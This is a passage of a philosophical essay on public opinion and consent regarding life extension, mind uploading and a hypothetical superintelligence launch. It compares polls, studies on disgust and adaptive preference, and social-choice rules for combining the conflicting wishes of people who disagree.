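People's objections also depend on what the chip is for. In the same survey, 77 per cent favoured implants that would help paralysed people move, so most people who refuse a chip for faster thinking don't object to brain implants in general. But 63 per cent thought widespread use of chips for faster thinking would be meddling with nature. Religion mattered more here than it had for life extension. 81 per cent of highly religious people thought this, as did half of the least religious.

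In 2019 and 2020 Pew surveyed people in 20 countries, including the United States, about changing a baby's genes. In the median country, 82 per cent said that doing it to make the baby more intelligent would be a misuse of technology. In India, however, 64 per cent thought it would be appropriate. A planner who treats American or European unease as the natural human response would be wrong about India, one of the world's two most populous countries.

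Pollsters have asked directly about prohibiting superintelligence. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Sixty per cent favoured banning the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87 per cent wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which also wants a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation.

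Groups that want a ban commissioned both polls, and the American figure combines two very different positions. Someone who wants to wait until superintelligence is safe might be a transhumanist who wants to live for 1,000 years. The polls partly support Haggstrom's guess that ordinary people would refuse Bostrom's gamble, but they don't measure how many would also refuse the prize if it came without the risk.

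### Disgust, purity and the uploaded scientist

Whether these opinions deserve weight may depend partly on where they come from. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) looked for the sources of opinions about mind uploading in four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read about a scientist who sends tiny machines into his brain. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy each to a computer. His body goes limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated his actions.

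In two of the studies, the researchers randomly varied the story. They told each of 160 visitors to a Finnish library that the scientist had moved his mind into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. For another 221 visitors, they varied whether his heart stopped and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. None of these changes detectably affected people's judgements, but the first experiment had only about 40 people per version, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

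The better-known results are correlations. People condemned the mind upload more if they were easily disgusted by sexual matters, such as hearing two strangers have sex, or if they valued purity, such as by agreeing that chastity is an important virtue. Disgust at germs and dirt made no difference. People who liked science fiction approved of the upload more.

These connections were real but fairly small. In the last study, of 303 people from Finnish student associations, each additional point of sexual disgust went with 0.17 points less approval, with both measured on seven-point scales. Two students at opposite ends of the disgust scale, but alike in purity and liking for science fiction, would differ by about one point in approval. The three measures together accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in approval. Across the four studies, even the analysis that explained the most left about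 two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The participants were volunteers, and on average they rated their disgust at the upload below 3 out of 7.

In the first study, the scale also averaged answers about whether the scientist had acted immorally with answers about whether his actions should be illegal, so we can't tell from the results who would ban mind uploading and who would merely disapprove. Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of the upload. This is doubtful, because they describe high scores on their suicide scale as showing approval of suicide, which would reverse the finding.

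Nobody has satisfactorily explained the link with sexual disgust. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Laakasuo suggested that the link may be reasonable, since digital people could reproduce by copying themselves and would not need sex. He later told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his group had found the link repeatedly but "cannot make heads or tails" of it. A separate study of 1,007 people, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, found the least approval among those who believe in a soul or an afterlife and feel strongly that their lives matter.

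Suppose that Martin condemns uploading and scores high on both scales. The correlation doesn't show that disgust produced his opinion. He may value chastity because he thinks the body is part of who a person is, and object to uploading for the same reason. Disgust also seems to have little effect on moral judgement in general. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined experiments in which researchers disgusted people with bad smells or unpleasant films before asking for their moral opinions. They found a very small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

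Even if disgust did cause Martin's opinion, that wouldn't make the opinion false, since true beliefs have causes too. A cause discredits a belief when it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. If Martin would recoil from anything strange involving bodies, his disgust at uploading isn't evidence that anything is wrong with it. But if he is unusually quick to notice when someone treats a person as an object, his sensitivity is a reason to listen to him. Laakasuo and colleagues think their disgust scale may partly measure this sensitivity, since one item is about learning that someone you dislike has sexual fantasies about you.

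The same question applies to people who approve. In one of the Finnish studies, they tended to be more afraid of death, and in all of them they tended to like science fiction more. If Martin's disgust discredits his opinion, Helen's fear of death and love of science fiction should discredit hers. It seems better to treat such findings as a reason to examine an argument more closely, whoever makes it.

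### Whether opposition fades once a technology works

Transhumanists often predict that people will stop objecting when they see the results, and in vitro fertilisation is their favourite example. According to the science writer Robin Marantz Henig, most Americans in a 1969 Harris poll thought that such methods of making babies were against God's will. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England on 25 July 1978. In a Gallup poll the following month, 60 per cent of Americans favoured the procedure and just over a quarter opposed it. By 2024, when the technique had produced more than ten million children, 82 per cent told Gallup it was morally acceptable.

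Opposition clearly did fade, but Louise Brown's birth may not be the only reason. Harris and Gallup asked different questions nine years apart, and Americans had changed their minds about many other things in those years. One objection has also lasted. In the same 2024 poll, 43 per cent said it was wrong to destroy frozen embryos left over from the procedure. Healthy children refuted the prediction that the procedure would damage them, but they could not refute the belief that an embryo has a right to life, because that belief was not a prediction.

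Human reproductive cloning, by contrast, has remained unpopular. In 2001 Gallup found that 88 per cent of Americans thought it morally wrong and 7 per cent thought it acceptable, and the share who find it acceptable has stayed below 20 per cent since. But nobody has ever shown that they have cloned a baby, so we can't tell whether people would still object if the technology worked. If a healthy cloned child had appeared in 2002, opinion might have changed as it did for in vitro fertilisation. Animal cloning is a better test, because scientists have been able to do it since Dolly the sheep. Most Americans said in 2001 that it was wrong, and most still said so two decades later.

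Opposition has lasted or grown in other cases too. Americans remain divided over abortion, which doctors have been able to perform safely for generations. In the European Union, Eurobarometer surveys found less support for genetically modified food in 2010 than in 1996, although Americans had been eating it for most of that time. Lobotomy lost support as people learned more about it, even though its inventor won a Nobel Prize for it in 1949.

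Pew Research Center also doubts that familiarity always brings approval. Americans who had heard at least a little about robotic exoskeletons, which strengthen the wearer, mostly thought them good for society, while those who had heard nothing were evenly divided. But among people who knew a lot about the algorithms that social media companies use to detect false information, 47 per cent called them bad for society and 40 per cent good. These comparisons are weak evidence either way, because people who already like robots presumably read more about them.

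To test the claim, a researcher would have to list technologies that many people thought wrong when they were first proposed, without looking at what happened next. The usual list starts with technologies that we now use, which leaves out any that people rejected so firmly that nobody built them, and any that people tried and gave up. The researcher would then need people's answers to the same questions before and after each technology arrived, with separate questions about using it, its effect on society and whether to ban it. It would also help to know whether individuals changed their minds or whether opponents died and younger people replaced them. This matters particularly for life extension, because opponents who used it would live longer, so younger people would replace them more slowly.

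Until somebody does this, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) shows that strong opposition *can* fade, which is a reason not to base a permanent law on a first reaction. But IVF is a poor guide to radical technology, because couples who disapproved of it could have children in the usual way and hardly notice that others didn't, whereas Martin would notice if his town were full of 240-year-olds.

It may also be unclear what would count as success. A healthy baby shows that in vitro fertilisation works. If the uploaded scientist says he feels wonderful, his friends may be convinced, but someone who thinks he is dead and the computer is running a good imitation would have expected the same statement.

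### Approval that the change itself produces

Even if opposition to life extension fades, and in 200 years nearly everyone is glad that Martin's side lost, that may not settle the matter. These people would have grown up in a world shaped by the treatment, and many would have had it themselves.

The philosopher L. A. Paul described the individual version of this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach us things we couldn't have learned any other way, and change the values we judge them by. One of Paul's examples is becoming a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that they love it and that you can't understand it until you try. You can't know beforehand what it would be like for you. You also don't know whether to consult your present preferences, which include a dislike of drinking blood, or those you would have afterwards.

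Paul thinks people facing a choice that would change them should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. A woman deciding whether to have a child can reasonably choose on that basis. It is harder to see how a society could do so when some members are curious, others are horrified, and all of them would have to live with the same outcome.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses the problem to argue against radical enhancement, by which he means improving human abilities far beyond what is now possible. Enhancement could be the wrong choice by a person's earlier values, and she could still be delighted with it afterwards. Blackford (2021) adds in *Destiny and Desire*, an article in the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that the same can happen to a country. Its citizens might adopt a policy whose results they would have hated if they had foreseen them, and later welcome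 those results because the policy had changed their standards.

Blackford doesn't think this rules enhancement out. He doubts that any values have authority over us regardless of what we care about, so he thinks we have to act on our present ones. But our present values usually include some openness to change. Children want to grow up, although they half know that adults care about different things, and medical students expect training to change them. Radical enhancement differs mainly in that nobody has yet been through it, whereas medical students can talk to doctors. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard, comparing enhancement to setting off on an adventure and medical training to aspiring to a role one has seen others fill.

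He therefore recommends proceeding through moderate enhancements and taking stock after each. This would give later people the role models that the first people lacked and limit the damage from a mistake. But the people who take stock after each step will judge it by values that the step has already altered. Suppose people who live to 90 approve of living to 110, people who live to 110 approve of 150, and so on up to 1,000. Ruth's descendants could end up in the world she refused even though no one has shown that she was wrong to refuse it.

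Blackford might reply that this is how we got here. If our ancestors had been able to foresee the future, he says, they might have prevented changes we now value, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and of many reasons for going to war. This is probably true, but our being glad of those changes can't justify them, any more than the gladness of people in 200 years can justify theirs. But we can give reasons for them. We can point to the men who went to prison for loving other men, and to the soldiers who died for a king's honour, and ask whether anything made up for it. Someone in 1800 could have understood those reasons, and a few people did. If the people of 2226 could give Ruth reasons she could follow, their approval would count for much more than if they could only tell her that she would have to be 300 to understand.

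If the life-extending drug also made everyone who took it pleased to have taken it, Helen's satisfaction would tell us nothing about her life, because she would be satisfied even if the drug had ruined it. Approval is evidence only to the extent that people would have withheld it if things had gone badly. We could learn more from people who took the drug and then stopped, because they could compare life with and without it, especially if some of them came back to Martin's town and said life there was better.

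Opponents of transhumanism could also argue that future people would approve of their choice. If the world banned life extension, children would grow up learning that 85 years is a good length for a life, and in 200 years most people might be grateful for the ban. Either policy would tend to produce a population that approves of it. Predicted approval is therefore a poor reason to choose either one, unless one population would have better grounds for its approval.

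Later approval matters in other ways. Once people are living for centuries and are happy about it, taking the treatment away would harm them, and their happiness counts towards their welfare. But their approval doesn't refute Martin's moral claim, because he wasn't predicting what people would come to like.

### Whether people accept death only because they must

The doubt about future approval also applies to what people think now. Everyone alive grew up knowing that they would age and die, and this could have shaped their wishes as thoroughly as any drug. The work of Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, helps make the suspicion that Ruth is merely resigned more precise. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discussed the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called this an adaptive preference, one that shifts to fit what a person can get, without her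 intending or noticing it. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might, and from learning through experience what one likes.

Some of the survey results look like sour grapes. Americans' median ideal lifespan was 90, a little more than they could expect to get, and people in 1900, when American life expectancy was under 50, would probably have given a different answer. Pew Research Center found that people who expected average lifespans to reach 120 by 2050 were more likely to want the treatments. Dragojlovic likewise found that Canadians who thought such lives plausible were keener on them. This is what Elster's idea would predict, since people have less need to talk themselves out of something they think they can have. But people who badly want long lives could also be persuading themselves that science will provide them.

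Age also seems to matter. In the Pew survey, 19 per cent of younger adults gave an ideal lifespan of 78 or less, compared with 6 per cent of those over 65. Older people, like the hospital patients over 80 who would hardly give up a month, may want more time as they near death.

Still, sour grapes can't be the whole explanation, because many people in these surveys turned the technology down even when asked to imagine they could have it. Elster also described the opposite fault, wanting something more because one can't have it. A transhumanist who longs for immortality could be making that mistake, and might find after 300 years that he had wanted it mostly because it was out of reach.

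Elster suggested that a wish is free of this kind of pressure if the person is also free *not* to do what she wants, because then necessity can't be what made her want it. Nobody's acceptance of ageing passes this test yet, because nobody is free not to age. The approval of people in a world remade by a superintelligence would be suspect for the same reason if they couldn't return to the old one. Helen's approval would be more trustworthy as long as she could stop the treatment whenever she liked.

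The standard would also vindicate some of her opponents. Suppose the treatment exists, is safe and free, and is offered at a clinic that Martin, at 84, could walk to. If he has thought about it and stays home, nobody can say he accepts death because he has no choice.

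## How to turn conflicting claims into one decision

Suppose a planner accepts that Martin, at 84, understands what the clinic offers and stays at home for considered reasons, and she gives his wishes the same weight as Helen's. She still doesn't know whether anyone should launch superintelligence, because she hasn't decided how to combine the wishes of people who disagree. Several rules treat everyone equally in some sense, but they give opposite answers.

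### Three rules for one divided population

This invented example takes only two figures from Bostrom, 40 remaining years of life without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one. The population is split into equal halves. Helen's half values all 1,400 years. Ruth's half values 40 years of life as it is now and gives a transformed life no value. This is an extreme assumption, since most people who would hate the new world would still rather live in it than die. People in Ruth's half object only to what would happen to themselves, so excluding external preferences would not change the planner's result. Let x be the probability that a launch kills everyone.

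The planner could simply add up the years that people value. Without a launch, one person from each half has 40 + 40 = 80 valued years between them. With a launch, Helen can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 and Ruth can expect nothing she values. The launch wins if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 80,

which is true whenever the risk is below 94.3 per cent. Now suppose the planner can guarantee Ruth's half their present way of life after a successful launch, setting aside whether anyone could keep such a promise. The total after a launch becomes (1 − x) × 1,440, and the threshold rises to 94.4 per cent. The guarantee preserves everything that half of humanity cares about, yet it hardly changes the answer.

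Alternatively, the planner could score each person's outcomes from 0 for her worst to 1 for her best. For Helen, death scores 0, a successful launch scores 1, and 40 years without a launch score 40/1,400, or about 0.029. For Ruth, life as it is now scores 1, while death and a transformed life both score 0. Never launching therefore totals 1.029. A launch with risk x totals 1 − x, which is lower than 1.029 even if the launch is perfectly safe. With the guarantee, success scores 1 for Ruth too, so the launch totals 2 × (1 − x), which is higher than 1.029 if the risk is below 48.6 per cent.

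The planner could instead require unanimity. Helen would agree to any risk below about 97 per cent. Without the guarantee, Ruth would refuse even a risk-free launch. With the guarantee, she gains nothing from a successful launch. She can expect (1 − x) × 40 years if the launch goes ahead and 40 if it doesn't, so even a tiny risk makes her worse off.

### What compensation could change

Ruth refuses because the guarantee offers her only what she already has. Suppose a successful launch would also give the people in her half something they want, such as a normal lifespan without dementia, and that this is worth ten more years of present life to them. Success is then worth 50 years to Ruth, and she should accept if (1 − x) × 50 is more than 40, which means the risk x must be below 20 per cent.

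| Rule | Highest acceptable risk, no guarantee | With the guarantee | With the guarantee and a benefit worth ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up valued years | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Score everyone from 0 to 1 and add | Never launch | 48.6% | 58.6% |
| Unanimity | Never launch | No risk at all | 20% |

Helen's half could give up much more than this. At a risk of 10 per cent, Helen would still gain from a launch that left her only 45 years if it succeeded. But she can't compensate Ruth with some of her extra centuries, because Ruth doesn't want them. She has to offer something Ruth values, and most of what she could offer would arrive only if the launch succeeded. One thing she can offer beforehand is a delay. A later launch would let Ruth's half live more of their lives in the world they know, and might also be safer.

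Economists sometimes use a weaker test than unanimity. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. A launch might pass that test even if Ruth received nothing. Under unanimity, it could go ahead only if she believed the payment was coming. Martin might refuse any payment, since he thinks the change is wrong and would regard an offer as a bribe.

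### Comparing how much people care

Adding up years assumes that a year Helen values is worth as much as a year Ruth values. Years are easy to count, but they may not measure how much either woman cares. Ruth's choices can show that she cares more about keeping her way of life than about her salary, but not whether she cares about it more than Helen cares about living to 1,400.

The rule that scores everyone from 0 to 1 avoids this comparison by giving each person the same range. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule based only on people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of mild conditions. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened his conditions, allowed preferences between gambles, and showed that only the 0-to-1 rule satisfies the new list. But they argued that any such comparison must violate Arrow's condition that a choice between two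 options should not depend on other options.

This has strange results in the divided population. Bostrom mentions that mind uploading could make lives vastly longer than 1,400 years. Suppose Helen's half adds a life of 14,000 years to the list of outcomes, although the launch under discussion couldn't provide it. On Helen's scale, 1,400 years now score only 0.1. With the guarantee in place, the highest acceptable risk falls from 48.6 to 8.8 per cent, so Helen's half has weakened its own case even though neither the launch nor the alternative has changed.

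Giving everyone the same range of scores may also be unfair. A man who would be slightly annoyed by the new world, and has no other feelings about it, gets the same range as someone who would lose everything she cares about. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this rule is the only way to compare preferences between people, and that it is unfair. He concluded that welfare can't consist in getting what one wants. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub disputes that the rule is the only way.

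Scoring from 0 to 1 is not the only option. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes Amartya Sen's objection that one could just as fairly give each person's worst outcome 0 and make the scores of all the outcomes add up to 1. With the guarantee, this method would raise the highest acceptable risk in the example from 48.6 to 64.2 per cent. The paper argues for equalising variance, a measure of how widely a person's scores are spread around their average. If we count each of the three outcomes once, that gives 48.9 per cent, almost the same as scoring from 0 to 1. All three methods still rule out a launch without the guarantee, which is somewhat reassuring for Ruth. But they disagree about a launch with the guarantee at a risk of 55 per cent, so a planner facing that choice would need to know which method was right.

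She would also have to trust what people told her. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no method of this kind is immune to lying unless it makes one party a dictator. Suppose the risk is 30 per cent and the planner offers the guarantee. If everyone scores the options honestly, the launch goes ahead, although Ruth's half would rather not run the risk. They could stop it by claiming that the guaranteed life would be worthless to them. Helen's half could exaggerate in return.

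### The pull of very large stakes

The case for adding up years is that it counts large gains in full. If Helen stands to gain over a thousand years and Ruth stands to lose 40, treating their claims as equal seems to ignore most of what is at stake for Helen.

But large enough gains can then outweigh everything else. At a risk of 10 per cent, without the guarantee, Helen can expect to gain 1,220 years from a launch, which outweighs the losses of 30 people like Ruth. The rule would favour the launch even if 96 per cent of humanity were like Ruth. It gives Helen much the same power as Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much more out of everything than other people do that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice them all to it.

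The result also depends on valuing very distant years as much as near ones. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and concludes that most people probably value additional years less as they get more of them. Discounting at 3 per cent a year, as before, cuts 1,400 years to 32.6 and 40 years to 18.2. If the planner adds up the discounted years, she should never launch without the guarantee, and with it she should accept a risk of up to about 28 per cent. If she scores from 0 to 1 instead, the limit is about 22 per cent. The two rules gave such different results before because Helen's half counted the years after 3000 at full value.

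A planner might instead give extra weight to whoever is worst off. In Bostrom's model, this favours an earlier launch. In the divided population, it favours Ruth's half, because a launch without a guarantee leaves them with nothing they value. Giving priority to the worst off can therefore speed up a launch or slow it down, depending on whether anyone would hate the result.

### The power of a veto

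Unanimity appeals to people who doubt that anyone can compare Helen's gain with Ruth's loss, because a change that everybody agrees to doesn't require the comparison. The economist Lionel Robbins thought that one ethical assumption would be enough to allow comparisons: that people in similar circumstances have an "equal capacity for satisfaction". In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Murray Rothbard replied that this assumption is hard even to make sense of, and he kept to unanimity.

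The rule also protects Ruth better than the other rules do. Nobody can outvote or outweigh her, and anyone who wants to launch has to find out what she would accept in return.

The drawback of requiring unanimous consent is that it gives power to anyone willing to hold out. From 1652, any deputy in the Polish parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Russia and Prussia found that they could paralyse the country by bribing one deputy, and Poland abolished the practice in 1791, shortly before its neighbours finished partitioning it. A worldwide launch would need more than eight billion people to agree. Some would refuse on principle, and others would refuse because the last person to agree could demand almost anything in return.

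A veto also favours whatever will happen if people fail to agree. If the launch would go ahead unless everyone voted to stop it, Helen's half could veto a ban at any risk below 97 per cent, and Ruth would have to ask for concessions. Requiring unanimity is therefore not neutral between them until somebody has justified the default.

### When the planner is unsure which view is right

So far the planner has known what she believes and has had to deal with people who disagree. She might also be unsure what is right, for example whether only welfare matters or whether Martin is correct that nobody should live for centuries. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, described a method for this problem that he had developed with Toby Ord. The planner imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote,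 and she does what they decide.

Bostrom gives the example of someone who is 90 per cent confident in egoism and 10 per cent confident in utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates concede nearly everything in exchange for what they care about most, so the person lives selfishly but gives part of his income to research on risks to humanity's survival.

Under a simple majority vote, delegates for one theory could ignore the rest if they made up 51 per cent of the total. To prevent this, the delegates are led to believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with every option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a small group of delegates something to bargain with. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this.

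*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She imagines a parliament of a hundred delegates, with each moral theory represented in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. Forty delegates care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also care about pigs but not clams, ten care about both animals, and twenty think that eating pork is always forbidden. If Kira followed her most probable theory, she would order the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which is few delegates' favourite but which none strongly opposes.

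A planner's parliament might look for a similar compromise. If most of her delegates cared about welfare and a few thought radical life extension wrong, those few might stop opposing medical research on ageing in exchange for a long delay before any launch.

One advantage of the parliament is that a theory doesn't get more seats for assigning higher stakes. Newberry and Ord mention a theory on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. If Kira multiplied each theory's probability by the stakes it assigns, this one could determine how she lived even if she thought it almost certainly false. In the parliament it would have hardly any delegates. The disadvantage is that the parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in separate votes. It can avoid this by voting on every decision of a lifetime at once, but nobody could work out the result.

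In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) replace the voting with a standard bargaining model by the mathematician John Nash, in which the parties reach the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. This version does much of what Bostrom hoped for, but so does weighing theories by probability and stakes, if the theories are first put on a suitable common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open which approach is better.

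The parliament is a poor model for a decision among real people. A planner might hear Martin's arguments and conclude that his view has a 1 per cent chance of being true. It would then get one delegate in a hundred, even if half the population held it. But Martin has a claim to a say in the launch because it would risk his life and change the world he lives in, however unlikely the planner finds his theology. A moral theory with no living followers, by contrast, could deserve many delegates if the arguments for it were good. Comparing strengths is the same mathematical problem for theories and for people, but the planner may wrong Martin by ignoring him, which she can't do to a theory.

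The lottery also wouldn't work in a real parliament. Newberry and Ord point out that real members would eventually notice that there was no lottery. Holding a real one would be worse, because supporters of a launch would have to win only once. If 1 per cent of people voted for a launch every year and a lottery decided the result, the chance of a launch within a century would be about 63 per cent.

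### Consent to heritable genome editing

Scientists and campaigners have sometimes proposed a consent condition for questions like these, which nobody has settled in practice by adding up scores. The longest experience with such a condition concerns heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that later generations can inherit.

In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The organising committee said it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee didn't say how to recognise such a consensus.

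The second condition soon weakened. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict rules. It wanted public discussion to continue but did not require public agreement. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had not waited for a consensus or resolved the safety questions. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

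The following March, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries revived the idea in the journal *Nature*. They proposed a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which a country could permit a particular use if its society had reached broad consensus, which they said meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority. They left each government to judge whether its citizens had reached that consensus, even if the government already wanted to go ahead. In 2020 an international commission set up by scientific academies asked only for "extensive societal dialogue" before a country decided.

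A government can hold a dialogue, publish a report and declare the dialogue finished, but it can't produce a consensus in the same way and might wait forever for one. This is a practical reason for the change from consensus to dialogue. However, people who take part in a dialogue and still say no have no assurance that their answer will count.

The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time", citing the lack of safety standards and rules and the unfinished public debate. In May 2025 three bodies representing cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Some of these objections would disappear if the editing became safe, but Martin's would remain.

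Citizens' juries can show what people think once they know more about an issue. Organisers recruit a small group, let them question experts for several days, and ask for recommendations. An Australian jury of 23 people met in 2021 to discuss genome editing. A British jury on the same subject met in 2022, and all 21 members had personal or family experience of inherited conditions. Most of the British jurors thought the government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious conditions.

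Such a jury comes closer to people's extrapolated preferences than a telephone poll does. But it can't consent on behalf of anyone else, and its membership may influence its answer. People who have watched a child suffer from an inherited disease know something the rest of the public doesn't. They also have more to gain than most people, so people who would rather no one edited embryos might reasonably ask for a jury of their own.

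### Consent to superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 100,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably.

These two conditions address different worries. Some people want to slow AI down because they expect it to kill them, while others would refuse even a perfectly safe superintelligence because of what it would do to human life. A ban based only on safety should end when the danger does, but one based on people's values may have no reason to end until those people change their minds.

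In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI because they think building it now would kill everyone. But as Bostrom points out, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world do so safely. Martin could support the ban but be horrified by the plan to engineer geniuses and build superintelligence later.

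The Statement's supporters are similarly mixed. Its preamble lists the loss of dignity, freedom and control alongside human extinction, so a signature doesn't show which of these someone fears. The public-support condition doesn't separate these fears either, since people may withhold support only because they doubt the scientists. Pollsters could distinguish people like Helen from people like Martin by asking whether they would still object to a launch that was certain to be safe, as only Martin would.

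Bostrom's 2026 paper lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move to less scrupulous countries, governments might exempt their armed forces, or enforcement might require a powerful and oppressive system of control. These problems would affect a ban of either kind. His warning that a temporary moratorium could become permanent is especially relevant to a consent condition. If no institution decides whether the public has agreed, the ban could continue after most people supported a launch, or a company could commission a favourable poll and announce that the condition had been met.

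### Who has to agree, and how many

The 2019 proposal on heritable editing would let each country decide for itself. That seems reasonable while few people are involved, though edited children will grow up and may have families abroad. Letting each country decide is much less reasonable for superintelligence. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, and even if they overwhelmingly supported a launch, the other 96 per cent would share the risk.

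In a worldwide vote, Europeans and Americans who expect the public to share their unease about enhancement might lose, since most Indians in Pew's survey approved of editing babies to make them more intelligent. Switzerland deals with a similar problem by requiring constitutional changes to win a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. A worldwide version could require a majority of people overall and a majority in most countries. That would protect small countries, but not people like Martin, who are a minority wherever they live.

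Some of the people affected also cannot vote. These include young children, who would live with the result longer than today's voters, and future generations, who would live with it all their lives. Old and ill people can vote but may die before the votes are counted. If a consultation took ten years, about 600 million of the people entitled to take part would die before it ended.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered how large a majority to require. The more people who have to agree, the less likely anyone is to suffer from a decision she opposed. But agreement also becomes slower and more expensive, and more people can hold out for concessions. The best majority depends on which problem is worse. Half the voters may be enough for a decision about a swimming pool. If a decision could kill everybody, people who are outvoted could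 lose their lives, so the argument supports a majority well above half. Haggstrom's "solid majority" fits this conclusion, though the argument doesn't supply a number.

Bostrom and colleagues avoid choosing a procedure and look only for policies that all sides could welcome, such as more work on safety. Such policies can go ahead while people disagree about everything else. But Ruth and Helen agree about safety research and disagree about whether to launch at all, and no policy that both welcome will settle that.

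### Why no launch should be the default

Under a consent condition, a launch doesn't go ahead if people can't agree. Supporters of the launch may object that doing nothing is also a choice, and that people die every day because of it. They may add that the world will change anyway. Ruth's grandmother would have found Ruth's society strange, and nobody asked her permission to create it.

One reason to wait by default is that people who decline a launch this year can accept it next year, whereas nobody can undo a launch. This holds for humanity as a whole, but not for people who die during the wait and lose their chance to benefit. The argument is strongest if the wait is short or makes the launch much safer.

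A better reason comes from Bostrom's own comparison with surgery. A doctor needs a patient's consent to operate but not to leave him alone, even if the operation would probably save his life. In an emergency, a doctor may operate on an unconscious patient because he can't answer, but Ruth and Martin can answer and have refused. Helen has said yes, but her consent covers only the risk to herself. Helen goes without a benefit if Ruth's refusal stops the launch, whereas launching because Helen accepts would expose Ruth to a risk of death that she refused to take.

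This reasoning wouldn't support a consent condition for every radical technology. If Helen takes a treatment that affects only her own body, she puts no one else at risk, and making her wait for wide public agreement would let strangers decide whether she lived. Editing an embryo falls between these cases, since the parents impose a risk on a child who can't consent, but not on the whole population.
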